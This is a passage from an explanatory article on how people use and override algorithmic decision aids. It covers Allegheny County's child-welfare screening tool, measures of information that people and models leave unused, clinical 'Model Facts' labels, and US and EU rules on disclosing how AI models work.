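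The researchers later recalculated the scores, and most were equal or close to those the screeners had seen. The study covered decisions from August 2016 to December 2017, as well as the 19 months before the tool was introduced. The researchers excluded cases where screeners had no choice or saw no score, which left 11,802 referrals.

Screeners did use the tool. They sent about 45% of referrals for investigation both before and after its introduction, but afterward more of those cases were high-risk and fewer were low-risk. Among referrals whose corrected score called for the mandatory flag, the share sent for investigation rose from 58% to 71%.

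They did not follow it blindly, however.

| Referrals | Sent for investigation |
| --- | --- |
| All with the mandatory flag on screen | 66% |
| Flag on screen, but not warranted by the corrected score | 57% |
| Shown score of 11 to 15, corrected score higher | Almost 60% |
| Shown score of 11 to 15, corrected score the same or lower | About 30% |

If screeners had relied only on what the screen showed, the first two rates would be equal, and so would the last two. Screeners also investigated the most serious cases about equally often whatever the screen showed, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low.

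The investigators' findings fit this pattern. Among investigated cases with a shown score of 11 to 15, more than half of those whose shown score was too low led to services, compared with 15% of the rest.

Screeners were worse at noticing scores that were too high than scores that were too low. They held back noticeably only in the top bracket, where they still sent 57% of the wrongly flagged cases for investigation. This may be because scores that are too high are harder to spot from the records. When the tool misses a family's history, the screener can open the file and find an obvious cause for concern. But a score may be too high because the tool missed a record that would have lowered it, such as one showing public benefits, which went with lower scores for 45% of families. A screener who saw that a family received benefits would have no obvious reason to think the score should be lower.

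### Did access to the records make the difference?

De-Arteaga and colleagues think continued access to the call and the records was a key factor. It gave screeners the correct version of data that the tool had wrong. The researchers add that the screeners had learned the job before the score existed and so knew how to read raw records, which may not be true of people hired later. The tool also gave no reasons for its scores. A list of its inputs might have exposed the false zeros, or led screeners to think they didn't need to open the file.

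These explanations are plausible, but the study could not test them because every screener had the same access. But in a survey for the county in February 2017, more than 60% of the screeners who responded said they rarely or never searched further when the score was high. Some had already looked through the records and formed their own view before they saw the score. Others saw no need to search because the score was based on the same data. Relying on the score for that reason is a sensible way to save time when the software works, but it fails when the software has misread the data.

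Part of the result may also have an explanation that gives screeners less credit. A recalculated score can include information that staff entered after the screening decision, such as a different person identified as the perpetrator. If information from investigations tends to raise the recalculated score, investigated cases will look as though their original scores were too low, even if no screener noticed anything.

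Suppose screeners see 1,000 referrals with scores of 11 to 15 and send 350 for investigation without knowing which scores are wrong. Later entries raise the recalculated score in 10% of the investigated cases (35) and 4% of the others (26). Screeners would then have investigated 57% of the 61 referrals whose scores now look too low and 34% of the remaining 939. These made-up figures are close to the real ones, yet they assume no skill on the screeners' part. The higher rate of services doesn't rule out this explanation, since an investigation that finds more problems probably adds more to the records.

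De-Arteaga and colleagues think these later changes probably affected scores less than the false zeros did, and they may be right. A stronger test would use only the cases where a false zero was the only difference between the two scores. The study is good evidence that screeners didn't simply follow the tool, but weaker evidence of how well they detected its mistakes.

The rise from 58% to 71% is also hard to explain. If screeners investigated serious cases equally often whatever the screen showed, the flag cannot explain the increase among cases it failed to mark. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no apparent change in policy or in the types of call at the time. Perhaps screeners learned from the tool which histories to worry about.

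Either way, the fault involved records that the model was supposed to include, and screeners could check those against the file. When the model omits a cue by design, the file may not contain it either, leaving the screener with only the phone call to go on.

### When screeners run out of time

Information helps only if people have time to use it. In late 2017, staff shortages and a rise in calls led screeners to sort reports into piles by how serious they sounded, before completing the full review or generating the score. A week or two later, the tool scored some of the reports in the "likely not serious" pile as high risk. Nobody in the office had reported the problem, and the county says it was lucky to notice. It has since begun monitoring how long each case waits for a score and a decision.

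In this case the tool drew attention to records that screeners had not opened when they relied only on the call. The reverse happened with the false zeros, where an office that relied only on the score would have missed histories that the software failed to read.

The evidence on children's outcomes covers the whole tool and the policy changes around it. Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024) summarises a Stanford University comparison of about 31,000 children referred before the tool with about 20,000 referred between October 2019 and March 2021. Removals from home in the six months after an investigation fell significantly (p < 0.001). For abuse reports, which the county must investigate without using the tool, the fall was smaller and not significant (p = 0.801).

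That is encouraging, but the county's summary does not include a test of the difference between the two falls, which is what matters here. The later period also includes the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. The evaluators adjusted for many factors, but they could not separate the tool's effect from the effects of everything else that changed. The summary also does not compare cases where the score was right with cases where it was wrong.

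### What screeners understood about the model

In the February 2017 survey, 94% of screeners understood what the score predicted and how it should inform their decisions, and 89% understood which data it used. The percentages fit a group of only 18 people, so 89% probably means 16 of them. Half were confident that the tool could assess risk. Screeners were concerned, for example, that the score could not allow for a family that was already improving with help from services, and that it could rest on outdated information.

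Nearly three-quarters occasionally came across a score that seemed inaccurate, and another 11% did so frequently. The county has since added a way for staff to report such scores. This is a useful addition to disclosure because staff can also inform the developers. Their reports may help the developers correct the model for everyone, whereas overriding a bad score corrects only one decision. The county was also developing automatic alerts for data that suddenly look different from the data used to build the model.

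*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) uses verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle. When their decision differed from the score, they pointed out that the algorithm lacked context and gave too much weight to the past and to certain risk factors. They were unlikely to change their decision to match the score, though Wildeman found no principled resistance to such tools.

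The caseworkers may well have been right that the algorithm lacks context, but it lacks context whether its score is right or wrong, so this criticism doesn't help anyone decide which scores to reject. "The mother started treatment last month, and the records don't show it yet" is a better reason because it identifies a fact missing from this score and suggests whether the score is too high or too low. A designer could ask for a specific reason whenever someone overrides the aid. Reviewers could then check whether overrides with specific reasons turned out better than those with general ones.

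### Why telling people about a missing cue may not be enough

Designers can also add prompts that ask users to consider information the model lacks, although the prompts in *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* did not necessarily improve people's predictions. The researchers' premise was that people often don't understand how the information available to a model differs from their own. Allegheny's screeners mostly did understand this, so they may have had less to gain from a reminder.

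Part of the difficulty is that a model's other weights can absorb some of an omitted cue's effect, as in the earlier what-if example. If serious allegations are more common in families with long histories, a score based on history will partly reflect how serious the allegation is before the screener hears it.

The three-cue example can show how much this matters. Suppose again that A and C have a correlation of 0.5, so that a model fitted without C gives A a weight of 0.8 instead of 0.6. An operator who adds w times C to the prediction leaves the following error, on top of the 0.23 that comes from chance:

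added error = 0.04 + (0.4 − w)² − 0.2 × (0.4 − w)

| Weight the operator gives to C | Added error |
| --- | --- |
| 0 (ignores it) | 0.12 |
| 0.3 (the best adjustment) | 0.03 |
| 0.4 (the true weight) | 0.04 |
| 0.6 | 0.12 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 |

An operator who adds C at its true weight still does well, but has less room to overreact. When the cues were independent, an operator could give C up to twice its true weight before doing worse than by ignoring it. Here the limit is one and a half times the true weight, and an operator who has just read a prompt about the importance of missing information may easily exceed it. A message stating roughly how much to adjust would be more useful, but designers need data on C to calculate that, and with those data they could often add C to the model.

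This also helps explain why disclosure has had mixed results. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, participants who learned which features the algorithm used made smaller errors. A list of features lets people check whether the algorithm already uses what they know. A prompt about what is missing may instead encourage them to give that information more weight without showing them how much it deserves.

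### Measuring the information that people and models fail to use

These studies leave designers with a practical problem. An aid may omit dozens of facts and use hundreds more, and nobody can read a full list during a phone call. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proposes a way to work out which information could improve decisions. It starts from the decisions people actually made and asks how much better an ideal decision-maker could do with an extra piece of information:

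value of a cue beyond a set of decisions = best expected payoff using the decisions and the cue − best expected payoff using the decisions alone

The ideal decision-maker uses the original decisions as evidence but does not have to follow them. A cue's value is zero if people have already made full use of it in their decisions, and positive if they have ignored it or used it badly. The same calculation works for an AI's predictions.

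In the earlier example with three independent cues, suppose the benefit is the reduction in unexplained variance. The AI predicts from A and B, the person predicts from A and C, and both give their cues the true weights.

| Cue | Value beyond the AI's prediction | Value beyond the person's prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.16 | 0 |

A has the largest weight in the AI's model, so an ordinary explanation would put it first. But the person already uses A, so showing it again adds nothing, and the explanation should show B instead. The 2024 paper suggests designing explanations around cues like B, which provide little information beyond the AI's predictions but a lot beyond the person's decisions. The person can use C to improve on the AI.

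The measure also detects cues that people see but underuse. If the person gives C a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.4, C's value beyond the person's prediction rises from 0 to about 0.09. Checking only whether the person had seen C would miss this.

A later paper, *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025), applies the idea to existing data on four tasks in which people stated their confidence in an answer before and after seeing an AI's confidence. The advice reduced people's errors more on tasks where the AI's confidence had more value beyond their first answers. This is useful because designers could calculate that value before deploying an aid. With only four tasks, however, ranking them by value and by error reduction would produce a perfect match by chance one time in 24.

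The 2025 paper also builds the measure into an explanation method called ILIV-SHAP. It adapts SHAP, a common way of showing how much each input moved a prediction, to highlight information that complements the person's own. People who saw ILIV-SHAP with the AI's predictions reduced their errors more than people who saw ordinary SHAP. This goes further than the earlier prompts, which pointed people to missing information without measuring how useful it was. But ILIV-SHAP explains the AI's prediction, so it can direct people to B but not to C.

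The 2024 paper acknowledges two limits of its approach. The value it calculates is what an ideal decision-maker could gain, and real people may gain much less. In the life-support simulation, for example, some participants opened the right reading but missed what it showed. The calculation also covers only combinations of cues that the researchers have recorded, so the table cannot include the value of how a caller sounded if nobody wrote that down.

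Decisions can still reveal that people have such information. If screeners' choices help predict what happens to children even after an analyst accounts for every recorded cue, the screeners must be using something that the records lack. In Allegheny County, this would directly test whether overrides reflect real knowledge from the call. Placements and services would be poor outcomes to use, because they depend partly on whether the county investigates. Injuries treated at hospitals would be better, because hospitals record them with or without an investigation, and the county has already linked hospital data to its referrals. The analysis would still have to account for investigations that prevent injuries, since these could make a good decision to investigate look like a false alarm.

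## Labels and disclosure rules for clinical software

Allegheny's screeners worked for the county that had introduced their tool, and most of them knew which data it used. But clinicians often use models that an outside company built and sold to their hospital. They can learn what such a model omits or where it fails only if someone who knows writes it down and the information reaches someone who can act on it.

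### A one-page label for a hospital model

In *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users*, Sendak, Gao and colleagues (2020) proposed a "Model Facts" label, laid out like the product information for food and drugs. They wrote it for front-line clinicians, who need to know when to use a model and when not to.

The need for a label arose at Duke University, where a team had built a model to estimate, at admission, a patient's risk of dying in hospital. The team wanted doctors to use it to start early conversations about goals of care, but during planning someone asked whether it could also be used to decide who should go to intensive care.

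Sendak and colleagues cite a pneumonia model from 2015 that rated patients with asthma as less likely to die. The model had learned from patients who received treatment, and those with asthma died less often because hospitals sent them to intensive care. Using the model to decide who needed intensive care would therefore have been dangerous. Suppose pneumonia patients with asthma die in 15% of cases on an ordinary ward and 5% in intensive care, while other pneumonia patients die in 10% of cases on an ordinary ward. The records would show a death rate of 5% for patients with asthma and 10% for the others. A hospital that gave its intensive-care beds to the patients with the highest predicted risk would send those with asthma to the ward and triple their risk of death.

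A model that predicts well can still mislead someone who uses it to choose an action. A label can prevent this without changing the model. In an earlier fact sheet, which appears in *Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model*, the Duke team told clinicians not to use the mortality score to prioritise patients for intensive care or to limit care.

The example that Sendak and colleagues give is a label for a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

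| Section of the label | What it covers |
| --- | --- |
| Name, locale and version | Which model this is, where it runs and which edition is in use |
| Summary | A short description of the model |
| Mechanism | How the model calculates the risk score |
| Validation and performance | How well it performs, including in the local population, with links to publications |
| Uses and directions | The task and the patients it is for |
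| Warnings | When not to use it |
| Other information | Links to further details |

The sepsis label has four warnings.

- Use the model only in settings where its developers have evaluated it.
- Do not use it after a patient has had a first episode of sepsis.
- Do not use it in an intensive care unit without further evaluation.
- Do not let it assign treatment automatically.

Performance figures are harder to act on. Developers often report the AUC, which is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than one without it. The 76% for Allegheny's second version is an AUC. Sendak and colleagues object that the AUC gives no guidance to a clinician facing an alert, because it ignores how common the condition is. Suppose an alert goes off for 80% of patients with sepsis and 15% of those without it. On a ward where 5% of patients have sepsis, 22% of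 the alerts are correct. On a ward where 1% have it, only 5% are correct, even though the AUC could be the same.

For this reason, the researchers want hospitals to write a new label for each setting and keep it up to date. They also want a committee to approve the model and the label, much as hospital committees already oversee medicines. *Accelerating health system innovation* describes how Duke combined its labels with interviews, group discussions and written feedback from the sepsis tool's users.

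None of the four warnings mentions a missing cue. A clinician would have to infer omissions from the description of how the model calculates its score, which takes the same effort as finding a missing node in an influence diagram. Sendak and colleagues also presented the label as a draft that needed rigorous testing. "Drug Facts" boxes, one of their examples, had already been tested in several randomised trials.

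### The US disclosure rule and its repeal

DIHI, the Duke institute that developed the label, notes in *'Model Facts' v2 label for HTI-1 compliance* that the federal rule HTI-1 cited its work several times. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs a certification programme for health-record software, issued the rule. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals and doctors need certified software to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments.

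HTI-1, which ONC published in January 2024, required developers of certified software to supply 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they included, such as a sepsis alert. According to ONC's *Overview and Key Dates* (2024), software could qualify under the older criterion through December 31, 2024, so the new one became compulsory the next day.

According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), the attributes covered who built and paid for the tool, its intended use and patients, its known risks, its training data, and how the developer had validated and would maintain it. Developers also had to manage the risks of these tools. Users had to be able to read the attributes in plain language, either directly on the screen or through a link, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). Most developers could therefore meet the requirement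 by showing the attributes only on request.

The law firm Hooper Lundy points out that the rule excluded predictive tools that a customer developed or added outside the certified product. For example, the rule did not require a hospital that built its own sepsis model to give its clinicians such a label.

In December 2025, ONC proposed to "fully remove" what it called the AI model card requirements, according to its summary of the proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026) reports that ONC received more than 6,400 comments on the whole package. The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the decision-support criterion unchanged.

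ONC published the final rule, HTI-5, on October 28, 2026. It dropped many of its other proposals, removing 14 certification criteria instead of 34, but it still removed the disclosure duty. The National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) lists the deleted provisions, which include the duties to support source attributes, to let users see and modify them, and to manage the risks of predictive tools. The change takes effect on December 28, 2026, just under two years after the disclosure duty began.

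### The FDA's test of whether a clinician can check the basis

One of ONC's reasons was that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal nondiscrimination rule. The FDA regulates medical devices, but a 2016 law excludes some decision software from that category. The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued that January, explains how the agency interprets the exclusion.

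To qualify, a developer must intend the software to let health professionals "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on them. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended use, the patient population, the required inputs, and how the algorithm was developed and validated. Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* adds that the software should show relevant information about the individual patient and other knowns and unknowns that bear on the decision.

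This overlaps with the old source attributes, so developers who want to avoid device regulation still have a reason to disclose them. That reason is weaker for software meant for urgent decisions. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that the FDA now counts time-critical use against a claim that clinicians can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations. That makes sense, since a clinician with seconds to act can't check much. But the FDA has not defined "time-critical", so it is unclear how this applies to some hospital alerts.

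The guidance also loosens the rules for software that gives a single recommendation. The FDA previously excluded software from device rules only if it offered a list of treatment options. According to Hooper Lundy, the agency now says it will not enforce those rules against software that gives one recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The flight-planning study gives some reason for caution, because pilots who saw one finished route tended to look less closely at the decisions behind it.

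The FDA's test concerns what a developer intends and supplies, not whether clinicians catch errors. In the life-support simulation, most of the people who followed a wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to reject it. An aid could pass the test, and so avoid review as a medical device, while its users make the same mistake.

The European Union's AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to give the organisations that deploy them instructions covering each system's purpose, accuracy and known risks. After a postponement, the duties for high-risk systems start on December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices. The instructions go first to the hospital, and the doctor may never see them.

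### Clinicians diagnosing with a biased model

In a randomised 2023 study, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues tested how faulty predictions affect clinicians who are not warned of the fault. They gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including test results and chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

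Each clinician assessed two cases without AI, three with a standard model's predictions and three with a systematically biased model's predictions. One biased model favoured pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the clinicians to also see explanations, which highlighted areas on the X-ray.

| | Diagnostic accuracy | Change from baseline, in percentage points (95% interval) |
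| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 73.0% | |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard model with explanations | 77.4% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with explanations | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased model did about four times as much harm as the standard model did good. If a model without explanations behaved like the biased one in more than about 20% of cases and like the standard one in the rest, clinicians would be better off without it. These results directly measure the damage from adopting a misspecified model, which the Mars-landing experiments could not do.

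With the biased model, explanations raised clinicians' accuracy by only 2.3 points (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2). A moderate benefit is possible, but even a 7.2-point gain would leave clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

The form of the explanation may be part of the reason. A highlighted area shows which part of the image the model relied on, but not what it inferred from it. The clinician still has to work out that the area is irrelevant, and then that the prediction is worth ignoring. Age bias is also a pattern across patients, so it is hard to see from three cases. In the hiring experiment, very few participants noticed the assistant's gender bias.

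These were written cases. Doctors on a ward can examine the patient again or order another test, but they also have less time for each decision, so it isn't clear which way real conditions would shift the result.

More recent evidence also suggests that image explanations add little. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI's predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and highlighted images. The gain from adding the images was not statistically significant and amounts to one extra correct answer for every five surgeons. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

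### Telling people where a model fails

If clinicians are told that a model over-diagnoses pneumonia in patients over 80, they don't have to deduce it from X-rays. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested statements like this outside medicine. They found that developers may leave a known failure in place because repairing it can create new failures elsewhere or require data that are expensive to collect.

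The 225 online participants each labelled 30 items in one of three tasks. They decided whether hotel reviews were genuine, what satellite images showed, or which species of bird was in a photograph. Some worked alone and some saw an AI's answers. Others saw the answers and also a warning on the ten items from two groups where the AI did badly. The "AI" was a script that gave the right answer for 19 of the 20 ordinary items, two of the five in one weak group and one of the five in the other. It was therefore right 73% of the time, although the researchers had told participants 90%.

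People with the AI and the warnings were more accurate than people working alone by about 14 percentage points on reviews and 8 on birds. The difference was not significant on satellite images, where people were already right about 90% of the time. But people with warnings did not do significantly better overall than people with the AI alone on any of the tasks, and that comparison isolates the effect of a warning. With about 25 people in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

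The best evidence for warnings comes from how participants did on two kinds of woodpecker, which the AI mislabelled four times out of five. Participants who saw only the AI's answers did significantly worse on these birds than participants working without it, so the aid had caused errors they would otherwise have avoided. Participants who also saw the warning did significantly better than those who saw only the AI's answers.

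The warnings on reviews did not significantly change participants' accuracy on the reviews that carried them. Cabrera and colleagues suspect that participants didn't know how to respond when told the AI was probably wrong. But there were only two possible answers, so participants could have reversed the AI's answer on every warned review and followed it on the rest. That would have given 26 correct answers out of 30, or 87%, compared with the roughly 70% they achieved. People may be reluctant to reverse an answer when they can't see anything wrong with it. In the bird task, the warning named the two species that the AI confused, which gave participants a specific comparison to make.

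Warnings may also have helped on ordinary reviews, where participants with the AI beat those working alone by about 20 points with warnings and 13 without them, though the paper reports no significant difference between the two AI groups. If the effect is real, participants may have taken the lack of a warning to mean the answer was safe. That was reasonable here, because the researchers had put warnings on both types of review that the AI handled poorly. In a hospital, the developer may not have found every type of case the software handles poorly, and the same habit would make the unknown failures more dangerous.

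Clinical experiments from 2025 and 2026 seem to have concentrated on explaining individual predictions and left this kind of warning largely untested on clinicians. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, researchers scrambled the explanations for an AI's insulin doses in ten cases without telling the doctors. This method can show whether doctors read explanations critically. To test warnings, researchers would have to make some of the doses wrong and tell some of the doctors which patients the model handles badly.

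### Matching the disclosure to someone who can act on it

A hospital can receive the same fact about a model in several forms. The table uses the pneumonia bias as an example.

| Form | Who can act on it | Possible action | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General label | Buyer or hospital committee | Refuse the model, or restrict it to patients under 80 | A clinician must remember it months later |
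| Warning on the case | Clinician | Look again for signs of heart failure | The software must be able to recognise the case |
| Training on known failures | Clinician | Learn what a wrong prediction looks like | Staff change, and developers update the model |

Some warnings are more useful to a committee than to a clinician. Health-record software normally holds a patient's ward and age, so a hospital could switch the sepsis score off in intensive care instead of relying on every doctor to remember that it doesn't apply there. The hospital could also switch it off for patients who have already had sepsis, if the record shows this reliably. A warning on the screen is more useful where the model still has some value, or where a clinician can check something that the software can't.

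The software cannot enforce limits on how people use a score. A doctor who is short of intensive-care beds may look at the mortality score and use it to decide who gets one, without pressing any button. The warning against that use has to reach the doctor beforehand, through a label or training.

A warning on the case can also do harm if it only makes clinicians suspicious of the model. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians working alone were right 73% of the time. Suppose a model is 90% accurate in general but 80% accurate for patients over 80. If a warning led clinicians with 73% accuracy to ignore the model for those patients, they would be seven percentage points less accurate than if they had followed it. Rejecting the model outright makes sense only where it is less accurate than the clinician. In other cases, the warning should name something to check, as the woodpecker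 warning did. The prompts about information a model lacks had a similar weakness, because they didn't tell people how much to adjust.

The best evidence for training comes from the life-support simulation, where people who had seen the aid fail were less likely to follow its later wrong diagnosis. Both failures occurred in the same experiment, so this doesn't show how long the benefit would last on a ward. Clinicians in *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, an interview study from 2026, wanted practice sessions and online courses as well as information inside the software. One suggested doctors would remember more if they could use the model on the day of the presentation. A practice session could include a few patients for whom the model is wrong, which would take little extra work once the failures are known.

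### Cost, unread labels and accountability

ONC argued for repeal on the grounds that clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care and that the burden of producing them discouraged investment. The Department of Health and Human Services expects HTI-5 as a whole to save $1.55 billion. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Information Session* (2026) estimated that the broader proposal would save more than 1.4 million compliance hours in the first year, or about 4,000 per developer. Neither figure isolates the burden of the model cards. Hospitals have little reason to expect lower prices, since ONC's analysis assumes that developers will invest the savings, as Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) points out.

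The claim about unread cards is plausible because it fits the vehicle experiments, in which some people never opened extra information that was one click away. However, ONC relied on reports from developers, who had an interest in ending the requirement.

The number of readers is also a poor measure of a label's worth. If only five of a hospital's 2,000 clinicians open the card, the usage rate is 0.25%. But if those five sit on the committee that decides whether to buy the tool, they can protect every patient in the hospital. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) makes this argument, saying that the attributes were mainly meant to let procurement officers, compliance staff and quality committees compare and audit products. According to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of those who commented on the issue opposed the repeal, and some made the same point.

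The California Attorney General (2026) compared the cards to nutrition labels and said they could tell a buyer, for example, whether the training data reflected particular groups of patients. Before any doctor saw a prediction, a hospital that treats many people over 80 could ask how the model performed for that age group. It would also be useful to know if the developer had never tested the model on such patients.

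Disclosure also creates a record. If a developer has stated in writing that a model is 85% accurate for certain patients, a hospital that measures 65% can demand a correction or stop using the model. Without the statement, the developer can say that it never promised more. The record is useful even if disclosure doesn't change bedside decisions, but only if the hospital measures the model's performance.

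That is a strong argument for disclosure to buyers, but it too lacks a direct test. The commenters describe what committees could do with the cards. They don't report how many hospitals rejected a tool, restricted it or found a fault because of a card. Two years was a short time to find out, and a survey of purchasing committees would have been better evidence than counts of clinicians' clicks.

Hospitals can still require the 31 attributes in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends, and ask for them again with each update. A large hospital system may get them easily, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power and may have nobody qualified to read them. Other commenters on HTI-5 warned that providers would have to check products themselves, and that developers might sell the lost functions back as premium features.

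Hospitals also need a record of what their staff do with the advice. Nonalgorithmic gives an example from a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatment in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. The clinicians approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not, or 58%. This doesn't prove that the AI was wrong each time, since it may have referred requests it could not settle to the clinicians. But a hospital that saw its clinicians overturn more than half of a tool's negative answers would know where to start looking for faults, including any that the developer didn't know about and so could not have put on a label.
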